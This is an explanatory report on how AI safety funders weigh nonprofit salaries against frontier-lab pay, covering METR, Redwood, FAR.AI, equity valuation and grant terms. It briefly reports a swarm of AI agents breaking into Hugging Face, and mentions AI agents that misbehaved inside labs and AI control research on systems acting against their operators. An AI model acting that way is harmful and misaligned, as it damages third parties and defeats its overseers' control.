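# How philanthropic funders decide what AI safety nonprofits should pay in competition with AI labs

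## Who funds independent AI safety research and who competes for its staff

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some happens at nonprofits funded mostly by grants. Both recruit from the same pool of researchers and engineers, but the labs pay far more, much of it in shares.

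Philanthropic funders see the effect of this difference in the budgets that nonprofits submit when they apply for a grant or a renewal, where salaries are usually the largest item. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's Form 990 (the public tax return of a US nonprofit), lists $1.1 million for executives and $3.0 million for other staff. When labs raise their offers, a nonprofit may need a larger salary budget just to keep the people it has. A funder such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, must then decide whether to pay the increase, pay part of it or spend the money elsewhere.

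### The employers

Frontier labs also employ safety researchers, so they compete with nonprofits and funders for staff. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some candidates for its jobs consider safety work at a big AI company, "where they could earn millions of dollars a year", comparable in impact to grantmaking. These candidates believe a lab offers both useful work and high pay. If they are right, a researcher who joins a lab's safety team instead of a nonprofit still contributes to the field, which loses only the work that person could have done from outside.

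METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help, and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. Foundations, individuals and pooled funds supply nearly all of its income, and it also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office.

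Redwood Research works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is acting against the people who run it. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organizations to analyze the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and granted it $36 million in November 2025.

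FAR.AI, founded in 2022, does technical research on topics such as robustness and deception in AI systems, and runs workshops for the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from five principal supporters and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Most of the money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which recommended a grant of $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025, according to its grant entry as copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier labs, backs another of the five supporters, the AI Safety Fund.

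MATS trains people for all of these employers. It began as a few students' side project, which Coefficient Giving funded with $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. Fellows work for some months under mentors from labs, nonprofits and government, and the stipend for the winter 2027 program is $6,400 a month. About 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security, by MATS's own count, and Berger says alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Philanthropic funders therefore pay to train some of the researchers whom labs later hire, and nonprofits must compete with the labs for them.

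Governments also recruit from this pool. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does its own research and funds research by others. OpenAI cited this record in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* when explaining a grant for outside work. Berger told Smith that government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff. He argued that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the same people.

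### Why outside researchers may need to come from the labs' own pool

AI labs argue that their models are safe, and the public has reason to want those arguments checked by people the labs do not pay. METR said in a fundraising appeal that these arguments are growing more complex and depend on details of how a lab trained a model and built its safeguards. Checking them requires first-hand knowledge of frontier safety research, so METR has to pay for "staff that might otherwise work at frontier AI labs". It said that hiring was the main constraint on its research, and that fundraising partly constrained hiring because of "skyrocketing comp" (compensation) at AI companies.

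METR was asking for donations when it wrote this, so the appeal is not neutral evidence of how much money would help. The reasoning is still sound for the kind of work METR does, where an assessor who knows less than the lab's staff can easily miss the weak step in an argument. It is a weaker reason for funders to support lab-level pay in jobs that need little inside knowledge of how labs train models, which may include some jobs at METR.

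### The funders

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, gave $60 million. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has distributed came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors and funds global health and farm animal welfare.

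Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Some of the money goes directly from a client's foundation to the grantee. Longview also manages funds of its own, and one supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It relies on outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Twelve took part in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. That is small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget, but a nonprofit with a second funder is in a better position if the first one objects to its salaries.

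The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose money comes from its large stake in OpenAI, which itself competes for safety researchers. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists model safety as one of the four areas where its resilience work is starting, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

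Funders also lose staff to their own grantees and to each other. Ajeya Cotra, one of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving AI strategists, left in 2025 and now works at METR. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for treating disease. Berger wrote in his letter that Coefficient Giving will not match the companies' total compensation, but that he was considering changes to make its pay more competitive. He also expected Coefficient Giving to support others in AI safety in doing the same.

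### How a grant becomes a salary

A funder agrees a budget with the nonprofit, which employs the researchers. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member called a grant investigator usually spends one to three months on a proposal. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator asks what work the nonprofit plans, how much money it wants and how it would use grants of different sizes. Senior staff then read a written case for the grant and give or refuse conditional approval. Occasionally they ask for changes first, such as adding money for a new hire. A separate legal entity makes the formal decision and pays the grant. This may be the Good Ventures Foundation or the host of a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, so a nonprofit that wants higher salaries has to make its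 case before conditional approval, while it is working on the budget with the investigator.

In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and to consider more once it had evidence of success. For founders of new AI safety organizations, it offers seed grants of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and its largest funding category reaches $200 million or more. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for these founders, Coefficient Giving says it wants budgets with "salaries that let your initiative compete for top talent".

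The length of a grant matters to pay because salaries continue after the grant ends. A nonprofit that raises its researchers' pay in the second year of a two-year grant will owe the higher amount in the third year too, without knowing whether a renewal will cover it. Some funders make the loss of a grant less abrupt. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the funder's farm animal program often gives one more year of funding at the same level when it declines to renew a grant, but does not guarantee this.

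Grants also differ in how freely the nonprofit may use them. General support is unrestricted, so the nonprofit can spend it on its own priorities, including raises. A restricted grant pays for a stated project. The nonprofit discusses any significant budget change with its program officer, and when the grant ends it must return any money it has not spent or committed, unless the funder grants an extension. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* also gives 15 percent of direct costs as the typical limit on indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, for grantees other than universities.

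Suppose a nonprofit holds a restricted grant of $1 million a year and uses the full 15 percent. About $870,000 remains for the project. If all of that goes to researchers who each cost $290,000 with benefits, the grant supports three. If competition from labs pushes the cost per researcher to $435,000, the grant supports only two. To keep the third, the nonprofit must ask the funder for more or find unrestricted money elsewhere.

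The nonprofit employs the staff, and its board makes the final decision on pay. The board sets the chief executive's salary and usually approves the ranges within which managers pay everyone else. A funder can question those ranges, offer a smaller grant or decline to fund the nonprofit.

### Base salary and shares

Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay. Lab offers typically add equity, which means shares in the company or rights to shares. Total compensation is the combined yearly value of base salary, bonus, equity and benefits.

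In a hypothetical offer, a lab gives a researcher a base salary of $300,000 and shares worth $1.2 million on the day of the offer. The shares vest over four years, meaning the researcher comes to own a quarter of them at the end of each year. Excluding bonus and benefits, total compensation is $600,000 a year, half in cash and half in shares. If the researcher leaves after one year, they keep the first quarter of the shares but forfeit the rest, which were worth $900,000 at the time of the offer. A nonprofit trying to recruit this researcher is competing with the unvested shares as well as the salary.

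Shares in a private company are hard to sell because no stock exchange trades them. Employees usually wait for a tender offer, in which they may sell some of their shares to the company or to investors. If the share price has tripled by then, the first quarter of the researcher's shares brings in $900,000, and the year's pay is $1.2 million instead of the expected $600,000. If the company lists on the stock market instead, a lock-up normally stops insiders from selling for some months, and the price may fall before they can. Two candidates with identical offers can therefore value them very differently, depending on what they expect the company to be worth.

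A nonprofit has no shareholders and can offer nothing equivalent to a lab's equity. METR's *Careers* page advertises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", a comparison that leaves equity out. In the invented case, a nonprofit that matched the lab's base salary would be paying half of the lab's total compensation at the original share price, and a quarter after the price tripled.

A funder considering a request for higher salaries needs to know how many more researchers the nonprofit could hire or keep, and how much of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. It also has to judge whom the new salary would attract, because pay closer to lab levels could bring in more capable applicants or people who care less about the mission. Finally, it needs to consider where the money comes from and whether it will last. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning stock market listings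 when Smith interviewed Berger, and much of the new philanthropy could come from shares owned by the labs' employees.

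## Comparing a nonprofit salary with a lab offer

METR says its base salaries compete with those of top AI labs, and job postings make this fairly easy to check. California requires most employers to include in their postings the salary range they reasonably expect to pay, and METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic and OpenAI all hire in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rule does not cover bonuses or equity, so postings allow a fair comparison of base salaries but leave out what may be the largest part of a lab's offer.

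### METR's advertised salaries since 2024

In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist and $180,000 to $420,000 for a research engineer. A lead role there paid $209,000 to $555,000.

In March 2026, METR merged its researcher jobs into one posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. This was almost the same range it had offered senior researchers the previous November. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to $285,548 to $503,116, an increase of 14 percent at the bottom and 12 percent at the top. Both versions left room to pay "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more. METR had also rewritten the job to center on running evaluations and to call for software engineering more than research science.

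METR's highest pay ranges of 2026 are for security specialists. In August, it offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, who would spend up to several weeks at a time inside a frontier lab investigating incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. Its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role had nearly the same maximum, $579,000, and required at least seven years' experience.

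Ordinary research jobs give a better comparison of METR's pay in 2024 and 2026. Their minimum salary in June 2026 was 59 percent above the 2024 minimum for engineers, and their maximum was 20 percent above. Compared with the 2024 range for scientists, the increases were 81 percent and 38 percent. The maximum for a research scientist in 2024 ($365,000) and the maximum for a security engineer in 2026 ($579,000) also differ by 59 percent, but that comparison is misleading because the jobs differ and METR was already offering up to $555,000 for a lead in 2024.

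The lowest advertised salary has therefore risen much faster than the highest. METR may be paying its junior researchers far more than before, or it may no longer hire people as junior as it would have in 2024. A funder reviewing METR's budget could find out which by asking what the same employees earned in both years.

METR's benefits add a little to these figures. METR matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8 percent of salary, although federal limits cap the match at about $25,000 a year for most people.

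### Other nonprofits and a government institute

Salaries at other AI safety nonprofits vary so widely that there is no single gap between nonprofits and labs. In November 2026, Redwood Research was advertising two research jobs at $350,000 to $850,000, according to *Redwood Research*, a page on the job board of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Redwood offered $250,000 to $300,000 for a systems administrator and $200,000 to $250,000 for someone to lead its personnel operations.

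Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, offered $250,000 to $500,000 in its 2026 posting *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco has advertised a research job at $170,000 to $220,000.

FAR.AI pays even less than METR. Its *Research Scientist* posting lists $120,000 to $190,000, and its *Research Lead* posting lists $170,000 to $270,000 for someone who will set a research agenda and build a team. The top of the Research Lead range is below the lowest salary METR advertises for a researcher. Location explains some of the difference, since FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and adjusts pay to where people live. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because FAR.AI also hires in Berkeley, where METR has its office.

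Government pay is closer to FAR.AI's. In its 2025 job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute said most offers to technical staff were between £65,000 and £145,000 (roughly $85,000 to $190,000), including a special allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. An institute paying at this level would have trouble keeping researchers whom METR or Redwood wanted to hire, even if no lab made them an offer.

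### What nonprofits have reported paying

Form 990 returns record what nonprofits actually paid, which a salary range cannot show. For a review of MATS's salaries, Ryan Kidd of MATS used ProPublica's database of these returns to collect the pay that AI safety organizations, and others connected with the effective altruism movement, had reported for 2019 to 2023.

Kidd found that these organizations paid well in 2023, most commonly about $178,000. The data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the median is higher than the most common value, so more than half of the people in the data earned over $178,000. Kidd also found that organizations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. Kidd guessed that this was mainly due to differences in funding, and perhaps partly to inconsistent pay policies. The 2026 postings suggest that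 the difference between Redwood and FAR.AI has lasted.

The data's main weakness is that a Form 990 omits most employees. Kidd acknowledged that many people earning under $100,000 were missing, but thought this made little difference to the yearly medians because the remaining data fitted the curve so well. That is not very reassuring, because apart from directors, officers and other key employees, a nonprofit has to name only its five best-paid staff above $100,000. At an organization with 30 researchers, most of those earning $150,000 would be missing too. The figures therefore describe senior staff better than they describe a typical researcher.

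Kidd left OpenAI's nonprofit out of the data because its best-paid staff worked for the company, but included Open Philanthropy's nonprofit, even though its best-paid staff probably worked for a related company too.

Tax returns also appear late. METR's return for 2024 covers a period before the 2026 increases, and returns for 2026 are not due until 2027. A funder who needs to know what a nonprofit pays now would do better to ask for its current payroll.

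### What labs offer in base salary

Anthropic's Alignment Science team does work similar to METR's and Redwood's. It studies how to control AI systems that might resist control, and checks models for dangerous tendencies before release. Anthropic's 2024 posting *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listed a salary of $280,000 to $600,000. In January 2026 its posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed an expected base salary of $315,000 to $340,000. By March Anthropic had raised that range to $350,000–$500,000.

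The top of Anthropic's range went from $600,000 to $340,000 and then to $500,000 in about two years, but salaries almost certainly did not move like that. A job posting can cover one level of seniority or several, and this affects the maximum more than the minimum. The minimum is therefore the better guide to how pay has changed.

| Period | METR, research jobs | Anthropic, Alignment Science | METR's minimum and maximum as a share of Anthropic's |
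|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 | $280,000–$600,000 | 64% and 70% |
| March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | 71% and 90% |
| June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | $350,000–$500,000 (March figure) | 82% and 101% |

METR's lowest advertised salary was 36 percent below Anthropic's in 2024 and 18 percent below in mid-2026. The difference at the top of the range had disappeared by then. METR's claim about its base salaries is therefore close to true for this team.

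Other lab postings support the same conclusion. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered $350,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, who studies what happens inside AI models. Redwood offers researchers the same range, perhaps deliberately. OpenAI offers a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 for a *Research Scientist*, which is not specifically a safety job, so METR's range is higher at both ends.

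Nonprofits also compete with labs for non-researchers, whom the labs pay less than researchers. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA listed some maximum salaries in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on the growth in AI safety hiring. OpenAI offered up to $325,000 for a data scientist on a safety team, and Anthropic up to $285,000 for an analyst working on issues such as child protection. Google offered up to $239,000 for a child safety strategist, plus shares and a bonus of up to 20 percent. A nonprofit hiring a policy analyst should compare its offer with jobs like these rather than with research jobs at $500,000.

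### How much the shares add

The labs' postings mention equity without giving its value. For Anthropic, the best public evidence is the updated prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that this averaged $106,920 per employee per month. At that rate, the average employee costs Anthropic about $1.28 million a year.

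Base salaries account for only a small part of this. Even if they averaged $400,000 across the company, which is probably too high, $880,000 per person would remain. Most of that is presumably equity, although benefits, bonuses and one-off charges may also contribute. The overall average covers every job at the company, and some very large awards may raise it, so we can't infer from it what a new safety researcher would receive. Anthropic is also unlikely to be typical, since The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* reports that it pays more than any other lab.

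Funders should disregard reports of extreme pay packages. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Only a handful of people receive such offers, and a nonprofit does not need to match them to hire a good research engineer.

Suppose instead that a researcher has two more ordinary offers. A nonprofit offers $450,000 in cash. A lab offers a base salary of $350,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year at their price on the day of the offer. The nonprofit pays $100,000 more in base salary, but the lab's total is $950,000. The table shows how that total changes if the share price moves before the researcher can sell.

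| Share price at sale | Lab salary | Value of one year's shares | Lab total | Lab total minus nonprofit salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by two thirds | $350,000 | $200,000 | $550,000 | $100,000 |
| Unchanged | $350,000 | $600,000 | $950,000 | $500,000 |
| Tripled | $350,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,150,000 | $1,700,000 |

The lab pays more in all three cases. The offers are equal when the yearly value of the shares falls to the nonprofit's lead in base salary. Here the lead is $100,000 and the shares are worth $600,000 a year, so the offers are equal at one sixth of that value, and the nonprofit pays more only if the shares lose more than five sixths of it.

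#### Risk

The researcher cannot know which outcome in the table will occur. Suppose they think the price has a 50 percent chance of staying the same, a 25 percent chance of tripling and a 25 percent chance of falling by two thirds. The lab offer's expected total, the average of the three outcomes weighted by their chances, is then $1.15 million.

Most people would accept somewhat less than that in exchange for certainty. Economists often assume that each doubling of income is worth the same to a person, whatever they earned before. On that assumption, the researcher would value the lab's offer the same as a guaranteed $1.02 million. The risk lowers the offer's value by about $130,000, but it is still worth more than twice the nonprofit's salary.

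These probabilities are invented, and real candidates will disagree about them. People who go into AI safety often expect AI to advance quickly, so they may be more optimistic about a lab's shares than an ordinary investor. But the share price could fall at the same time as the lab cuts jobs, and an employee would then lose both savings and salary.

#### Vesting

If the $600,000 in the example is one year's portion of a four-year grant, the full grant is worth $2.4 million on the day of the offer. At many companies, no shares vest during the first year, so someone who expects to leave after ten months should count them as worth nothing.

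Vesting matters even more when a nonprofit tries to recruit someone who already works at a lab. Suppose the researcher took the lab's offer a year ago and the share price has since tripled. The three quarters of the grant that has not yet vested was worth $1.8 million at the time of the offer and is worth $5.4 million now. Leaving for the nonprofit would mean giving up those shares along with the lab salary. A new hire joining the same team today might also receive $600,000 a year in shares, but valued at the new price. At that price, the researcher earns $2.15 million a year and the new hire earns $950,000 for the same job.

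#### Tax

Tax narrows the difference in dollars. Many labs and other technology companies grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. When the employee receives the shares, the US government generally taxes their value as ordinary income, as it does salary. At the incomes in the example, a single person in California pays about half of each additional dollar in federal, state and payroll taxes. If the share price does not change, the lab's $500,000 lead is worth roughly $250,000 after tax.

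An employee of a private company may owe tax on shares before they can sell them. Companies often avoid this by delivering the shares only after a stock market listing or a sale of the business. Until then, the employee owes no tax on them but has none to sell. Other forms of equity, such as options to buy shares at a fixed price, follow different tax rules, so two grants with the same stated value can be worth different amounts after tax.

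Anthropic's job postings list optional matching of equity donations, a benefit that makes the lab's offer more valuable to a candidate who plans to donate shares.

#### Private and listed shares

Employees of a private company cannot spend the value of their shares or move it into other investments until there is a tender offer. They also cannot be sure of the price, because the latest valuation may come from a funding round months earlier. A cautious candidate will therefore value $600,000 of private shares at less than $600,000 in cash.

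Listed shares are much closer to cash. Once any lock-up has ended, employees can usually sell their shares soon after they vest, at a public market price. The price can still fall before vesting, but after that employees bear the risk only if they choose to keep the shares. Google DeepMind employees who receive shares in Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company, are already in this position.

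Anthropic's employees may soon hold publicly traded shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, states that the shares on offer have never had a public market and that the company has applied to list them on Nasdaq. The Next Web reported in August that some researchers wanted to secure equity before the labs listed. After a listing, candidates would have less reason to discount the shares in an Anthropic offer, so the effective gap between that offer and a nonprofit salary could widen even if Anthropic offered no more than before.

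### Which gap a funder should use

Base salary is the right comparison for checking whether a nonprofit's pay ranges are out of line with the market, but it is a poor guide to whether the nonprofit can hire. By mid-2026 METR had almost closed the gap in base salary with Anthropic's Alignment Science team, yet it was still short of people. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talent. The Chinese financial site 金融界 summarized the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a title that begins "Can't hire even at $500,000 a year."

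Equity may be part of the reason, since a salary of $503,000 is well below the total a lab can offer. Another possible reason is that very few people have the skills METR wants, in which case higher pay would mostly move them between employers. METR gave money a larger role in its fundraising appeal than Barnes did, so we can't tell from METR's own statements how much each cause matters.

Expected total compensation is a better measure of what a researcher gives up by choosing a nonprofit. But a funder who applied Anthropic's average of $1.28 million to every job would overstate the gap for most of them, because many applicants have no lab offer. A new graduate may be choosing between FAR.AI and a university post, and FAR.AI's $120,000 may be the higher salary. A personnel manager at Redwood has different alternatives from a Redwood researcher, and someone who cannot move to California may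 have few opportunities to work at a frontier lab.

For a particular hire, the relevant gap is between the nonprofit's offer and the person's best actual alternative. If that is a lab job, the nonprofit needs to know the base salary, the value and date of the share grant, how much has vested and when the person could sell. It can then repeat the calculation above, using the candidate's own view of the share price if they are willing to give it.

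A funder cannot make this comparison for every employee of every grantee, but it can ask a nonprofit that wants to raise salaries which candidates turned it down in the past year, which employees left, and what they went on to earn. If two engineers left for lab packages worth $950,000, raising their salaries from $400,000 to $450,000 would have closed less than a tenth of the gap. The same raise might have kept both engineers if they had left for another nonprofit offering $440,000.

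## How funders influence what their grantees pay

A nonprofit's board sets its salaries, but a funder can influence them through the size and terms of its grants and by telling managers what it considers reasonable pay. Most funders have published little about how they use this influence.

### What funders have said about salaries

Coefficient Giving has no public salary scale or cap for its grantees. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work. The money could pay salaries on projects lasting six months to two years, or support a research nonprofit as a whole. Promising applicants had to submit a budget, but the call did not cap or suggest salaries.

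Since then, Coefficient Giving has begun to encourage higher pay, as Berger's letter suggested it would. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says its staff often encourage the strongest grantees to plan bigger budgets, including "higher salaries to compete for top talent". It gives no amounts and adds that not every organization should grow.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gives small grants to individuals, has published a rule for setting pay. It often offers about 70 percent of what it expects a person would earn in industry, especially if the person is new and unproven (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023, *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*). A fund manager estimates the industry salary for similar work in the same place, then compares 70 percent of it with the amount requested. If the two are close, the applicant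 gets what they asked for. If they are far apart, the manager may change the amount, but is more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so an applicant who asks for too little may be underpaid.

The fund wanted researchers to be able to do useful work without a huge financial sacrifice, but also wanted to save money and discourage people who were only after the grant. Some of its grantees could have earned over $400,000 a year doing similar research at a lab, and 70 percent of that is $280,000. One reader asked why the fund did not use academic salaries instead, since much of the work was academic research. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund can't provide.

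The rule does not specify whether industry pay includes equity. If a lab offers a researcher a $350,000 base salary and $600,000 a year in shares, 70 percent is $245,000 if the fund counts only the salary and $665,000 if it counts both.

Neither Longview nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to have a public rule on salaries. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes both funders without mentioning one. For its Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview adds to its usual assessment by asking whether a project has a public case that appeals to many kinds of donor and whether it would benefit from several funders. Neither question is about pay, though very high salaries might make the public case harder.

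Outside AI safety, some organizations base pay on need. AIM, which helps people start charities, lets founders set their own salaries out of their seed grants. According to AIM's *Public service announcement*, these salaries used to fall within a narrow range even though the founders' circumstances varied a lot. AIM now advises founders to pay themselves according to their needs, with no required range or ceiling. This could suit a founder with children or debts, but it would do little to help nonprofits compete with labs, whose offers do not depend on need.

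### Ways to change a grantee's pay

A funder has the most direct control over pay when a restricted grant covers particular jobs. The grant investigator can question a salary in the budget, approve a lower one, or suggest a higher one. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, described spending most of the job trying to get better proposals rather than choosing among those that arrive. In one case, a researcher asked for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged a more ambitious plan, and the conversations ended in a $1 million grant that led to a new company. An investigator with that much influence over a plan could also persuade a nonprofit that its salaries are too low.

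Employers and funders often judge whether a salary is reasonable by benchmarking it, which means comparing it with pay for similar jobs elsewhere. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends global health charities, hired a consultant to benchmark its chief executive's pay. The consultant identified 97 possible comparison organizations, of which 65 had the necessary data. According to the resulting advice to GiveWell's board, the chief executive's base salary was at the 48th percentile, meaning it was higher than at about 48 percent of the comparison organizations, while total compensation was at the 26th percentile. A 20 percent raise would have brought total compensation up to the average but put base salary at the 61st percentile.

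The result of benchmarking therefore depends on which organizations the board includes and whether it compares salary or total compensation. METR's pay would look generous next to FAR.AI's, competitive with Anthropic's base salaries, and far behind Anthropic's once equity is counted. A funder that asks for benchmarking without choosing the comparison group leaves that choice, the most important one, to the nonprofit.

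General support lets the nonprofit set its own salaries, and longer grants make it safer to promise a raise. Kairos, which runs programs to bring people into AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million for three.

A bigger grant does not necessarily mean higher pay. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and its yearly support is rising from less than $8.5 million to nearly $23 million. But Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so most of the extra money may go to hiring more people. Kairos doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. To find out whether pay has risen, a funder would need to compare the same employees' salaries before and after the grant.

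A funder can also pay extra to keep one person at a nonprofit. If a researcher earns $200,000 there, and the funder would pay $300,000 for the same work done independently, the funder could offer the $100,000 difference instead of letting the researcher leave. Bergal and colleagues list a small grant of this kind, $15,000 toward the living costs of someone working at a think tank.

Paying one person more can put pressure on a nonprofit to raise other salaries. In the discussion *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, an economist described two nonprofits that wanted to hire people from better-paid jobs at GiveWell and the Gates Foundation. Both candidates liked the role, but neither nonprofit would match their salary. The new employee would have earned more than their supervisor, so the nonprofit would have had to raise many other people's pay. The next-best candidates were nearly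 as good, and the nonprofits decided the difference wasn't worth the cost. An outside top-up avoids changing the nonprofit's salary scale, but colleagues may still find out and ask for the same.

Finally, a funder can reject a proposal. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its priorities. Rejection is a clumsy way to control salaries, because a nonprofit that loses its main grant may be unable to pay anyone. A funder would usually do less damage by offering a smaller grant or asking about the budget before approval.

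### Redwood's uneven income

Redwood Research has had to pay its staff every month, but it has received large grants at irregular intervals. In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totaling $9.42 million. In 2022, it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and Longterm Wiki's copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $5.3 million more in June 2023. All of these grants were for general support, so Redwood could decide how much to spend on salaries.

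Redwood then had almost no income for a year. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists revenue of $22,100 for 2024, against expenses of $2.92 million. The November 2025 grant ended this gap, and The Next Web found it in grant records as $36,566,000. Within about another year, Coefficient Giving had recommended more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood expand.

| Year | Grants from Coefficient Giving | Redwood's reported finances |
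|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million | |
| 2022 | $10.7 million over 18 months | Assets of $14.0 million |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | Expenses of $12.6 million, assets of $12.0 million |
| 2024 | | Revenue of $22,100, expenses of $2.92 million, assets of $6.56 million |
| 2025 | $36.6 million | |
| 2026 | More than $70 million over two years | |

These figures make Redwood's finances look more erratic than they were. US accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record all of an unconditional multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. A nonprofit can therefore report a large income one year and almost none the next, even if the payments arrive steadily. Redwood's assets at the end of 2024 would also have covered more than two years of spending at that year's rate.

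The drop in expenses is also smaller than it seems. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a profile of the nonprofit's finances, shows that $5.1 million of the 2023 expenses were grants to others. That leaves about $7.5 million for Redwood's own work, and spending still fell by about 60 percent the following year.

Three researchers at Redwood's current advertised maximum of $850,000 would have used up almost all of its 2024 spending. The 2026 grant provides roughly $35 million a year, which can pay for a much larger team. But staff who join on these salaries will expect them to continue after two years, and no other funder except perhaps Longview or the OpenAI Foundation could easily replace that money. Renewing a grant well before it runs out, as Coefficient Giving seems to have done in 2026, makes these salaries less risky to offer.

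### A shortage of grantmakers

Mendel reported that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators. Coefficient Giving's annual letter later reported totals of $46 million and $157 million. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so each investigator would have handled about 70, or more than one a week, if they had split the work equally. Other staff helped with larger grants, for instance by checking whether an organization had a healthy board, but an investigator with this workload has little time to examine individual salaries.

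Coefficient Giving committed $168 million across technical safety, security and training programs in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to keep up. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that would encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval could help a nonprofit that needs money to make a counteroffer before a candidate accepts a lab's offer, but it also leaves the investigator less time to ask which employees would stay only if they got a raise.

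Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring more investigators. When it offered Mendel a job, there were no other candidates left. It wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather do research. People who already know the field well tend to be settled in their jobs, and some strong researchers lack other skills that grantmaking requires. In 2026, it tried to hire more than ten grantmakers and other senior staff, calling itself "acutely capacity-constrained" (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

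Other funders are short of staff too. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview has 13 people working on AI safety and will give $350 million in 2026. It estimates that the OpenAI Foundation has two people and will give $250 million.

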